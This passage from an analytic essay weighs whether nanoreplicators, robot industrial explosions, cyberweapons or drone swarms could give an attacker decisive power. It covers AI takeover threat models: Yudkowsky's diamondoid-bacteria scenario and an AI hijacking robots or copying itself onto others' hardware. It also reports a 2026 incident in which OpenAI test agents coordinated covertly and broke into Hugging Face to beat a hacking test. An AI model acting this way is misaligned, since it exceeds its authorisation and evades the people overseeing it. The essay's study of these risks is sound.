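### How fast molecular replicators could spread

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) gives the most detailed account of those limits. Freitas estimates that the simplest machine able to eat living matter would contain about 70 million atoms and take at least 100 seconds to copy itself. Earth's living matter weighs about five trillion tons. About 23 percent of this is carbon, enough for a little over a trillion tons of carbon-based machines. Reaching that mass from a single machine would take about 109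 doublings, or three hours at 100 seconds each.

A machine that small could travel no faster than the wind, at about 10 metres a second, so it would need roughly a month to spread around the world from one place. An attacker could fairly easily shorten this time by releasing machines in many places. With 100 evenly spaced sites it falls to three days, and with 10,000 to six hours.

Scarce elements are a bigger obstacle. The designs that existed in 2000 were between 4 and 8 percent sulphur by weight, but living matter is only about 0.2 percent sulphur. Collecting enough sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower, increasing a copying time of 100 seconds to more than an hour. A better design might use less sulphur.

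The most important limit is heat. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of these machines would use about 100 megajoules of energy, more than five kilograms of dry wood release when they burn. This energy would end up as heat, and the faster the machines multiplied, the hotter the Earth would get. He calculates how long the last doubling would take at different temperatures:

| Rise in the Earth's average surface temperature | Time for the last doubling |
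|---|---|
| 4°C | 19 months |
| 19°C | 4 months |
| 39°C | 7 weeks |
| 92°C (water boils) | 12 days |

An attacker therefore has to choose between speed and stealth. Freitas thought climate scientists would immediately notice about 4°C of warming, so his main estimate is that an attack near the threshold of detection would take about 20 months. A slower attack would produce less heat, but it would give defenders years to find the machines by sampling soil, water and air. It might also fail to outpace regrowth, which would require the machines to consume somewhere between 0.4 and 10 percent of all living matter every year.

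The 20-month estimate is probably several times too long, because it counts 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter, although only 23 percent of that matter could become machines. Counting only that 23 percent reduces the time to between four and five months. Drexler thought that near-perfect chemistry might need only a thousandth of the 100 megajoules, in which case the last doubling could take about 14 hours with the same 4°C of warming. Nobody knows how to design a machine that efficient. Plants, after billions of years of evolution, use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they capture, so a threefold improvement on 100 megajoules is much more plausible than a thousandfold one.

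Some attacks would produce much less heat. Freitas also considers airborne machines that run on sunlight and take their carbon from carbon dioxide. In his simple model, which ignores the time the machines need to spread, one machine could multiply enough to dim the sun by 1 percent in 1.85 days and block it out in two days. Defenders who noticed the machines only at 1 percent dimming would have about 3.5 hours to respond. Detecting them at a millionth of that density would extend the warning to only about 14 hours. Freitas suggests defenders could clean the air in about a day by releasing tiny machines with nets from a million sites, but they would have to build and distribute these machines beforehand.

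The heat limit also doesn't protect people from machines designed only to kill them. By Freitas's formula, 0.7 grams of machines drilling through a person's tissue could be fatal within an hour. Enough machines to kill eight billion people would weigh about 5,600 tons, and building them would release less heat than the Earth absorbs from the sun in a hundredth of a second. The machines could spread quietly and then attack everywhere at once. As a defence, Freitas proposes putting about 100 billion microscopic monitors in every person's body to check each cell once a day.

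These defences would require the same technology as the attack, so they would be useless against an attacker who had it first. They might also be dangerous. Freitas and Merkle mention that Bill Joy, a computer scientist and prominent critic of nanotechnology, objected to the idea of a global shield of defensive nanomachines.

### Could anyone build them?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, thinks a superintelligence could defeat the world with self-replicating machines. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* describes an AI that emails DNA sequences to a company that turns them into proteins, then persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a crude factory that builds better machines, and eventually "diamondoid bacteria" that live on sunlight and air. The bacteria get into people's blood and "strike on a timer".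 Yudkowsky presents this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, since it might well find a better method.

In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the blogger titotal (2023), a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, reviews how far the real research had got. A project from the early 2000s aimed to build structures out of diamond, a few atoms at a time, and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Almost all its publications were theoretical. One reported simulations of a tool meant to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The best version pulled the atoms back off in four out of five trials, and two of the tools would stick together if they touched. In a later simulation the tool worked every time, but titotal doubts that result.

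Only one laboratory team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, tried to do this with real diamond. It gave up after ten months because the atoms on a diamond surface are extremely hard to see, which makes it hard to tell whether an attempt has worked. The team switched to silicon and flipped a tiny mechanical switch. titotal guesses that nanofactories are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all.

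Several readers objected that slow progress by a few human scientists is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. titotal had deliberately considered only the next decade or so, and assumed no explosive increase in AI's abilities. He also argued that even a very capable AI would have to wait for parts, samples and experiments, and that accurate simulations can take weeks on a supercomputer. One reader replied that a patient AI could wait weeks or months if nobody noticed what it was doing. This reply works if the AI needs a few dozen experiments in sequence, but not if it needs thousands.

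Others said that diamond was only an example and that engineered bacteria would work just as well. But people who defend a conclusion with one mechanism and switch to another when the first looks doubtful should become at least slightly less confident in it. How much less confident depends on how many separate routes to the conclusion there are.

bhauth (2023), in *grey goo is unlikely*, attacks the idea from chemistry. Molecules that control reactions in living cells have to bend in order to grab other molecules and release them, so a rigid diamond tool would be bad at this. Without water inside it, a tiny machine's parts would clump together. Building diamond at ordinary temperatures requires chemicals that would destroy the rest of the machinery. A replicator that solved all these problems would probably look much like a living cell, and evolution has already made good use of most of the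 chemistry available to cells. One reader answered that bhauth considers the problems one at a time and often assumes a single way to solve each, whereas a designer could change many things at once. The same reader suggested that biological machines could do the multiplying while others, made of harder materials, produced things that biology cannot.

Yudkowsky expects artificial machines to beat living ones mainly because they could be stronger. Weak forces hold much of a protein in shape, while strong chemical bonds run throughout diamond. titotal points out that strong bonds also form the backbone of every protein, and that proteins are useful partly because they are flexible. A follow-up post, *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, adds that a large diamond crystal resists impacts less well than some protein materials.

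The critics are more convincing about free-living diamond machines, because nobody has taken the first step in building one. But they have shown only that these machines are difficult to build, not that they are impossible. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) likewise found no consensus on whether the broader technology was feasible. If a superintelligence built such machines, they could come closer than any other candidate to killing everyone before anyone could respond, though it might find modifying a microbe much easier.

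### Robots that build robots

A robot industry would need no new chemistry. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI able to do every job a person can do remotely could also operate a robot. Robots could then staff the mines, power stations and factories that produce more robots. The number of human workers would no longer limit growth, so output could keep doubling until something else ran short.

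The best-known estimates come from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. In *The industrial explosion*, Hadshar and Davidson (2025) expect three stages. AI would first direct human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and with existing physical technology the whole system could copy itself about once a year. Eventually, molecular manufacturing might shorten the copying time to weeks or days. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week.

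Going from one million robots to ten billion takes about 13.3 doublings (log₂ 10,000). That would take about 13 years if the number doubled every year, 13 months if it doubled every month, and three months if it doubled every week. Whether a robot industry could be a surprise weapon or would be a long economic boom therefore depends almost entirely on the doubling time.

The estimates of weeks or days rely partly on comparisons with living things, many of which multiply quickly. One reader of *The industrial explosion* questioned whether evolution had found the fastest possible rate, since a superintelligence might design something better. That is a fair question, but the comparison also favors machines, because bacteria in a laboratory are given ready-made nutrients, while a robot industry would have to start with rock.

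### Robot production today

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate how many robots the world made in 2025:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arm | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | About 3.5 years |

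The humanoid figure doesn't predict the future well. Production started from almost nothing, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work. A stock of 16,000 humanoids would need about 19 doublings to reach ten billion, six more than in the example above.

If robots became good enough at the end of 2027 for demand to be practically unlimited, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would require unusual luck. They assume that ordinary people run the expansion without a superintelligence or much help from the robots, so their estimates describe how an industrial explosion might begin.

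### The fastest industrial expansions

American aircraft production rose from about 5,900 in 1939 to about 96,000 in 1944, roughly four doublings in five years. It more than doubled in both 1940 and 1941 but grew by only 12 percent in 1944. Output of some products grew faster. By Denain and Rivière's yearly growth rates for the Second World War, American fighter production doubled about every eight months, tank production about every five and a half months, and synthetic rubber production slightly faster than that. The synthetic rubber industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build.

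These industries could grow so quickly because they took workers, steel and machine tools from the rest of the economy. Car factories switched to making military vehicles. A robot industry could do the same at first, but it would eventually have to expand the mines, steelworks and power stations too. Its growth is then better compared with that of a whole economy. China's economy grew by about 10 percent a year for three decades, doubling about every seven years, in one of the fastest sustained expansions ever.

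Robots should be able to beat that easily. They do not need 20 years to grow up and learn a trade, they can work at night, and they don't consume most of what they produce. Doubling every year therefore seems possible once robots can do nearly all the work. Doubling every month is much harder to believe with anything like present technology, because robots would have to build and equip factories in a few weeks. A new factory now takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

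### What could run out

Ten billion robots weighing 60 kilograms each would weigh 600 million tons. If their number doubled every month, factories would have to make half of them in the last month. Those 300 million tons are about twice the world's monthly steel production, not counting the material for new factories. An industry could melt down old cars and buildings, which contain far more steel than it would need. Rarer materials would be a more serious problem. If each robot's motors contained one kilogram of rare-earth magnets, ten billion robots would need ten million tons of them, which would take decades to produce at today's rate of a few hundred thousand tons a year.

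The robots would also need energy. Ten billion of them, using an average of 500 watts each, would need five terawatts, more than the world's present electricity consumption. Solar farms producing an average of 40 watts per square metre would have to cover about 125,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Greece. There is enough land, but making the panels takes energy, which limits how fast the industry can grow. If a panel takes a year to produce as much energy as was used to make it, a purely solar-powered industry can double at most about every eight months, even if it uses all its energy to make more panels. Doubling every month would require panels that produced that much energy in about six weeks, or a large supply of fuel from elsewhere.

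Some parts are much harder to make than others. Humanoid robots need precise gears called reducers, which slow a motor's output and increase its force. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's existing production of reducers would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of it went to them. They expect this shortage to ease, because reducers do not require the extreme precision of computer chips, and a surge in demand might raise output 10 to 30 times by 2030.

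Chips are likely to be a longer-lasting problem. The NASA team allowed seven tons for its chip plant, but one machine that prints today's most advanced chips weighs about 150 tons, more than the whole lunar seed. A leading chip factory takes years to build and depends on hundreds of specialised suppliers. Robots could use simpler chips for many tasks but would need advanced ones for most of their computation.

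Suppose a robot industry could make 96 percent of its own equipment by weight and had to get the rest from human-run factories. Each ton of outside parts would support 25 tons of machinery, which would be very useful at first. But once the robots were using all the outside parts available, their industry could grow only as fast as that supply. The people who controlled the last 4 percent could also stop the industry. A superintelligence would probably try to design those parts out, as the NASA team did with exotic materials, though this would make the machines less efficient.

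### Growing in plain sight

A country could not hide a robot industry's mines, factories and solar farms from satellites. If the number of robots doubled every month from a starting point of one million, it would reach about a billion after ten months and take more than three further months to reach ten billion. Rivals could refuse to sell parts, sabotage power lines, bomb factories or build a robot industry of their own. A country with nuclear weapons could deter some of these attacks while its industry grew. It might then gain a decisive strategic advantage through the world's largest economy and army, but it would still face its rivals' nuclear weapons.

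The value of a head start also depends on the doubling time. If two countries' robot industries grow at the same rate but one starts six months earlier, the earlier one will be about 1.4 times as large as the other if they double yearly, and 64 times as large if they double monthly. The leader would keep that advantage until resources ran short. Falling slightly behind would therefore matter little in a slow industrial explosion but could be disastrous in a fast one, so the country behind in a fast one would have a strong reason to attack early.

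An AI acting for itself would have no nuclear weapons to protect its factories, but it might not need any. Companies and governments want millions of capable robots, so they would probably welcome the expansion and pay for it, and they could watch every factory go up without recognising a threat. The AI would then have to take control of machines that others had built and owned, and its success would depend on how well the owners had secured the software.

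## Cyberweapons

A cyberweapon is software that damages, disables or takes over an enemy's computers, or the machines those computers control. It costs almost nothing to copy and can cross the world in seconds. Armies, power grids and banks all depend on computers, and many of them run the same few programs, so a single flaw could expose a large part of a country at once. It is much less clear whether a cyberattack could do enough lasting harm to win on its own.

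### The "cyber Pearl Harbor"

People have warned of a "digital Pearl Harbor" since at least 1991, when the president of an American security company used the phrase, according to the notes to an article by the political scientist Jon Lindsay. The most famous warning came in *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, a speech by Leon Panetta (2012), then US Secretary of Defense. He said attackers could derail trains carrying lethal chemicals, contaminate the water in major cities or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. His main evidence was Shamoon, a virus that had ruined more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company two months earlier. The company had to replace the computers, but it kept pumping oil.

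Panetta's worst case was several cyberattacks at once "in combination with a physical attack on our country". So even in the best-known warning about cyberweapons, he did not claim that one could win a war by itself.

In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2011), Thomas Rid argued that an act of war has to be potentially violent, a means to an end, and political. He knew of no cyberattack that met all three conditions, so he classed cyberattacks as sabotage, spying or subversion. John Stone replied in 2013 that war requires force, but that force does not have to kill anyone. The label matters little to whether a cyberweapon could be decisive, because sabotage that disarmed a country would still defeat it. Rid's stronger point was that, after two decades of warnings, no cyberattack was known to have killed anyone.

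Erik Gartzke argues in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that a cyberattack changes the balance of power only if the attacker uses other forces to exploit the damage before it is repaired. Engineers can usually repair a disabled power grid or airport quickly. He compares cyberattacks to the artillery barrages of the First World War, which cleared enemy trenches but still needed infantry to take them. Cyberweapons therefore mostly help countries that already have strong armies.

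Cyberweapons are also hard to use as threats. Gartzke calls them "use and lose" capabilities, because revealing one shows the victim what to fix. Anonymity makes coercion harder too. A victim cannot give in to an attacker it can't identify, and may doubt that whoever is making the demands carried out the attack.

The real Pearl Harbor supports his argument. Japan meant the raid to buy time to seize oil fields in Southeast Asia and prepare its defences. It had the army and navy to do so, but still lost the war. A purely digital attacker would also face an angry, fully mobilised enemy, but would have no means of seizing resources such as oil fields.

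### Stuxnet

American and Israeli agencies reportedly built Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. Lindsay describes it as the first network attack known to have caused physical damage across a border. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) found that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than normal breakage would explain. According to the Christian Science Monitor, the plant had 8,692 centrifuges installed at its peak, so the loss was about 12 percent.

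A later report by the same institute that Iran Times quotes said the damage slowed the plant's expansion but not the build-up of enriched uranium. The institute added that 1,000 centrifuges might be a serious loss for Iran, which perhaps had the materials for only 12,000 to 15,000.

Lindsay concludes from Stuxnet that cyberweapons slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones. In Lindsay and Kello's *A Cyber Disagreement*, he notes that the American government had reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme, on top of what its intelligence agencies had already spent on skills and equipment. Stuxnet's designers made the centrifuges less efficient instead of wrecking the plant, apparently because a spectacular failure would have given them away. Iran had weak defences, including default passwords. Once outsiders had discovered the worm,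 security experts around the world analysed it and published fixes for free.

But the worm did get into a plant whose control systems were not connected to the internet. And an attacker who needed to win only once, and did not mind being discovered afterwards, would have less reason to hold back.

### Speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) argues that cyberattacks disappoint because attackers struggle to achieve speed (little time between starting work and causing harm), intensity (severe harm to many targets) and control (only the effects they intend) together. Hackers who hurry have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes. Reaching more systems, or more sensitive ones, makes discovery more likely. Careful hackers can reduce these risks, but they need more time or must accept a smaller effect.

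He tests this on five operations against Ukraine, all of which he links to Russia:

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, May 2014 | 3 months | Disabled computers days before a presidential election | Within 20 hours |
| Power grid, December 2015 | 19 months | Blackout for 230,000 people | 6 hours |
| Power grid, December 2016 | 31 months | Loss of about 200 megawatts in and around Kyiv | 75 minutes |
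| NotPetya, June 2017 | 6 months | Wiped about 500,000 computers in Ukraine | Data lost permanently |
| BadRabbit, October 2017 | 12 months | Locked computers at about 200 targets | Reversible |

The blackouts ended quickly because workers went to the equipment and operated it by hand. The power companies had found signs of the intrusion months before the 2015 attack but did nothing, so the hackers succeeded partly by luck. The hackers spent another year building a tool for the 2016 attack that could have caused lasting damage to equipment, but a basic mistake stopped that part from working. Missiles have since done far more harm to the same grid.

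NotPetya was by far the most damaging of the five. It spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and reached 65 countries, including Russia, where it hit the state oil company Rosneft. Maschmeyer estimates that it cost Ukraine about 0.5 percent of a year's economic output, or roughly two days' worth. The United States responded with sanctions. The same hackers later reused most of NotPetya's code in BadRabbit. They controlled its spread more tightly, and it achieved almost nothing.

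Five operations by one country are a weak test of the theory, and almost any failed attack can count as a loss of control. Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objects that the theory ignores several factors that affect how useful cyber operations are. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replies that cyber operations become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. If so, they are least suited to an attack that would have to decide a whole conflict at once.

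The theory is less reassuring about an attacker with no allies or economy to protect. NotPetya was a failure of control largely because it harmed bystanders and Russia itself. An AI trying to disable every country would not count that harm as a failure. But its weapon would still have to work on each target, so mistakes like those of 2014 and 2016 would matter as much to it as to any other attacker.

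Russia also combined a cyberattack with an invasion, as Gartzke recommends. About an hour before its troops entered Ukraine on February 24, 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat, whose customers included the Ukrainian armed forces. The damage spread well beyond Ukraine. A German manufacturer lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines, though they kept running. Viasat eventually shipped about 30,000 replacement modems. Ukrainian commanders had other ways to communicate, and the attack on Kyiv still failed.

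### The alarmed side's best case

Lucas Kello argues that cyberweapons are "expanding the range of possible harms between the concepts of war and peace". He thinks they are cheap, hard to detect and expensive to defend against. In his reply, Lindsay asks why there have been so few major attacks if that is true.

The most skilled states have held back from a decisive cyberattack probably because they trade with their rivals, fear retaliation and want to save their best tools for a war. In February 2024, American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to be able to disrupt those networks in a future conflict. A count of attacks would not include those intrusions.

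Cyber damage can also be lasting. In a 2007 test, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory used only computer commands to wreck a large generator. Hackers who could do the same to many large transformers, which are slow to replace, might cause a blackout lasting months. Nobody has shown that this is possible on a national scale, and real grids have protective equipment that works independently of the computers. But Gartzke's argument depends on fast repairs, so it would be much weaker if an attack destroyed machines.

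### An accidental test

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The crash was an accident, but it shows how much disruption can follow when the same component fails on many computers at once.

Most of the harm was done in the 78 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew the update. Withdrawing it didn't revive the crashed machines, and technicians had to restart many of them by hand. Even so, about 97 percent of the affected computers were working again within six days.

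The 8.5 million computers recovered so quickly partly because they were few. Microsoft estimated that the update had hit less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. If each repair takes 15 minutes, 100,000 technicians working eight hours a day could fix them all in under three days. With a hundred times as many broken computers, the same technicians would need almost nine months. They would start with hospitals and power companies, and many owners would repair their own computers. But calling cyber damage temporary assumes that there are enough people to repair it, and a large enough attack could exceed their capacity.

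A hostile update would also be worse than a faulty one. CrowdStrike's customers still had their data, knew the cause within hours and got instructions from the company that had made the mistake. After NotPetya, the shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. It finished in ten days, but only because one office in Ghana still had a clean copy of some essential data. A power cut had disconnected that office's server before the worm could reach it.

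An accidental air gap saved Maersk. Organisations can create the same protection deliberately by keeping copies of their data and software offline. They can also use several kinds of system, which makes them less likely to lose every computer at once, since both NotPetya and the CrowdStrike failure affected only Windows computers. But their staff then have more kinds of system to maintain, each with its own flaws.

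Manual control, the last resort, worked in Ukraine because the equipment was old and the staff knew how to run it without computers. A newer, more automated grid may lack manual switches and staff who can use them. Isolation also has limits, as Natanz showed, because even a disconnected system needs occasional updates, spare parts and visits from technicians, any of which can bring in malware.

### What AI changes

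Maschmeyer's trade-off applies to hackers of a given skill. More skilled hackers could be faster, do more damage and make fewer mistakes at once. AI that could study an unfamiliar power grid in an afternoon would remove much of the reason the 2016 blackout took 31 months to prepare. It could also test the attack on copies of the target's software, although it might not know exactly how the target had set up its equipment.

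AI is already good at finding software flaws. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 and patched 43 of the flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that one of its models had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed most of them. A month later, Anthropic said that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in important software, and that more than 99 percent of them were still unpatched.

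That last figure partly reflects how new the discoveries were. In one Firefox release the same month, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. But Mozilla has full-time engineers and a browser that updates itself. Volunteers maintain much of the world's other software, and the computers in factories and power stations may go years without an update. AI has therefore made it much faster to find flaws than to fix them everywhere.

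*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) compared AI attackers and defenders in 23 contests of 15 minutes each. In each contest, two teams had identical computers with security flaws, and each team used one AI agent to attack the other team's computer and another to protect its own, for a total of 46 attackers and 46 defenders.

| Result | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Attacker broke in | 28.3% |
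| Defender patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept all services running | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and kept every intruder out | 15.2% |

The defenders seemed to have a clear lead until they also had to keep their services running. Under either of the stricter standards, the difference between attack and defence was not statistically significant. But 46 attempts are too few to detect a moderate difference, so this does not prove that the two sides were equal. The defenders also started with full access to their own machines, while the attackers got only an address. The agents used a model from May 2025, which is far behind today's.

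Twelve of the 23 contests ended in draws, and only three of the 11 wins came from an attacker capturing something. The other eight went to the side that kept its services running better, and defenders sometimes broke their own services.

If ordinary failures become common, attackers could benefit because operators may take longer to recognise a real attack. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported that officials and the companies saw no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage, but the US director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on hurried patching of flaws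 that AI had found.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The clearest example of AI agents attacking on their own comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype it did not intend to release. After discovering the break-in, OpenAI brought in outside experts, including CrowdStrike.

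OpenAI also let in METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. Three researchers spent a total of six days there for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their findings were much worse than the first reports, which had described one or two agents. According to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The agents were trying to get past a test of their hacking ability. Forlini (2026) adds in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything about the incident.

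The agents attacked only one technology company and were trying to do well on a test, so the attack is weak evidence about how much lasting damage they could have done. It is better evidence about stealth and coordination. Human hackers would have needed to recruit and trust hundreds of accomplices, whereas these agents organised themselves inside a company whose staff were supposed to be watching them.

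### A "splendid first cyber strike"

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike", which leaves the enemy completely unable to strike back by the same means. This would be very hard to achieve by breaking the enemy's computers, because a force for cyber retaliation can be small, cheap to duplicate and easy to hide. It can be a few dozen people with laptops and copies of their tools on a disconnected drive, perhaps in another country. They may already have hidden software in the attacker's networks that will act if it stops receiving a signal.

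The attacker would also need many flaws to remain secret until the day of the strike. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied a private collection of flaws that software makers did not know about. They estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7 percent of them each year. If a strike depended on 50 such flaws, and each had an independent 5.7 percent chance of discovery, the chance that all 50 would still be secret after a year is

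0.943^50 ≈ 5 percent

Holding two flaws for each of the 50 targets, so that each has a spare, would sharply raise the chance of having at least one left for every target, to about 85 percent. But if defenders with AI found half of all flaws each year, the attacker would need nine per target for a 90 percent chance. AI could also find those extra flaws for the attacker, so the result depends on which side finds them faster and how quickly defenders install the patches. The discoveries would probably not be independent, because a defender who found one flaw might recognise related ones. The strike would also use up any remaining flaws, since every defender still online could start patching them.

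A better approach would be to let the enemy retaliate but make sure the retaliation failed. A country with the best AI could use it to find and fix the flaws in its own networks before attacking. This would work like missile defence, except that defending one more computer would cost very little. It would also arouse little suspicion, because every country is supposed to secure its own networks. Old equipment would be the main weakness, since the enemy could get in through a single forgotten control system.

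Even a completely successful cyberattack would leave the enemy's armed forces in place, including nuclear weapons whose command systems do not rely on the internet. Cyberweapons therefore do well on speed and scale once prepared, and often on stealth, but badly on completeness.

An AI acting for itself might find working computers more useful than disabled ones. It could steal money, copy itself onto other people's hardware or take over machines that can move. If capable robots become common, a hijacked fleet could provide the physical follow-up that Gartzke thinks cyberattacks need. The owners could respond by cutting off the electricity, which would soon stop robots that have to recharge every few hours.

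## Drone swarms

Drones could supply the physical force that cyberattacks lack. They can find and kill soldiers and find and destroy vehicles and parked aircraft, and the cheapest cost a few hundred dollars. A drone swarm is a group of many cheap drones that coordinate with one another, so they don't each need a pilot. People often call any large drone attack a swarm, but Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) reserves the word for groups that share information and adapt together. By that definition, a hundred drones are not a swarm if they fly routes chosen before launch or if each has its own pilot.

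Coordination can greatly reduce the number of drones an attacker needs. Suppose an attacker wants to hit 1,000 targets, one drone is enough to destroy each, and every drone has an independent 90 percent chance of being stopped. If planners assign each drone to a target in advance, they need about 87 per target, or 87,000, for a 90 percent chance of hitting every target. If the surviving drones can see which targets are still intact and switch to them, about 10,400 drones give the same chance. The lower figure requires that the drones can communicate despite jamming and have enough range left to reach a new target.

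### What armies have in late 2026

Neither Russia nor Ukraine had used real swarms on a large scale by August 2026, according to Militarnyi. Russia often launches hundreds of Shaheds, long-range attack drones of Iranian design, in one night, but they mostly follow assigned routes. Ukraine's drones coordinate better, but only in groups of roughly three to 25.

In *NATO Drones*, Fink and Westlake (2026) report that software from the company Swarmer has supported more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine since April 2024, with a human operator confirming the target. Fink and Westlake help develop such systems, so they have an interest in promoting them. Their total also does not show how many missions involved several drones working together. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a simpler use, in which one operator sends out a group of cargo drones, software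 plans their routes, and the operator takes manual control only in the last few minutes. A battalion that adopted the system doubled its deliveries within a month.

Other countries have made less progress in using swarms in combat. In November 2026 the Pentagon was still developing software to let one person direct a mixed drone fleet (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). In March, Chinese state television showed Atlas, a system that launches drones from a vehicle. Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, cites a Chinese state research institute's warning that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat. The evidence from recent wars therefore comes mostly from piloted or pre-programmed drones.

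### From Nagorno-Karabakh to Ukraine

In September 2020, Azerbaijan attacked Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh, a region within its recognised borders that it had lost in the 1990s. It won in 44 days. Its drones helped destroy about 60 air-defence systems early in the war, and many commentators credited the drones with the victory.

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) disagree in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*. Most of Armenia's air defences were Soviet designs from the 1960s and 1970s, and their crews lacked skill. Azerbaijan flew old, uncrewed propeller planes as bait, and Armenian radars revealed their own positions by tracking them. Azerbaijan also spent over three times as much on defence and had Turkish help. The drones became less effective when Armenia brought in better jammers and missiles, but these were too few and came too late. Azerbaijani infantry still had to capture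 the town of Shusha before Armenia accepted a ceasefire.

Both sides in the Ukraine war have enormous numbers of drones. Ukraine made 3,000 to 5,000 first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by live video, in 2022 and about 3 million in 2025, according to Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower*. *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn) counts about 4 million drones and robots of all kinds in 2025 and expects 5 to 6 million in 2026. By comparison, the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of a recent competition, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026).

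Horowitz and colleagues estimate that drones cause 75 to 85 percent of casualties at the front in Ukraine. Kasapoğlu, in *Ukraine’s Drone War*, gives 70 to 80 percent. Both estimates may be too high because drones film their own strikes and artillery shells do not, but drones are clearly the leading cause of casualties. That does not make them decisive, since artillery caused most of the casualties on the Western Front in the First World War and the stalemate there still lasted for years.

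Most drones also fail to hit anyone. Ukraine claims to have killed or wounded a little over 400,000 Russian soldiers in 2025. If drones caused 80 percent of those casualties, Ukraine made about 12 drones for each soldier they killed or wounded. Many of those drones were for scouting or carrying supplies, but a stock of a million drones would still cause far fewer than a million casualties.

### The raid on Russia's bombers

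On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front, with 117 FPV drones it had smuggled into Russia and hidden in trucks. Preparations took 18 months. Just Security says the drones cost about $117,000 in total and destroyed or damaged more than 40 aircraft worth over $7 billion. American officials estimated at the time that up to 20 aircraft were hit and about ten of those destroyed.

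Even by Ukraine's figures, the raid hit only about a third of the cruise-missile carriers at Russia's main bases. Russia kept the rest, along with its land-based missiles and submarines. In October 2026, 16 months after the raid, Ukrainian air defences shot down 14 of the Kh-101 cruise missiles that bombers carry, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026).

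The raid was not a swarm attack. Militarnyi credits its success to planning, smuggling and timing, and notes that one exceptional strike does not give a country the ability to keep making them. The raid would have failed badly as an attempt to disarm a nuclear power, even though bombers parked in the open are the easiest nuclear forces to hit. It is much stronger evidence that an attack can be prepared in secret, because Russia's security services apparently missed 18 months of preparations inside their own country during a war.

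### Have drones changed war?

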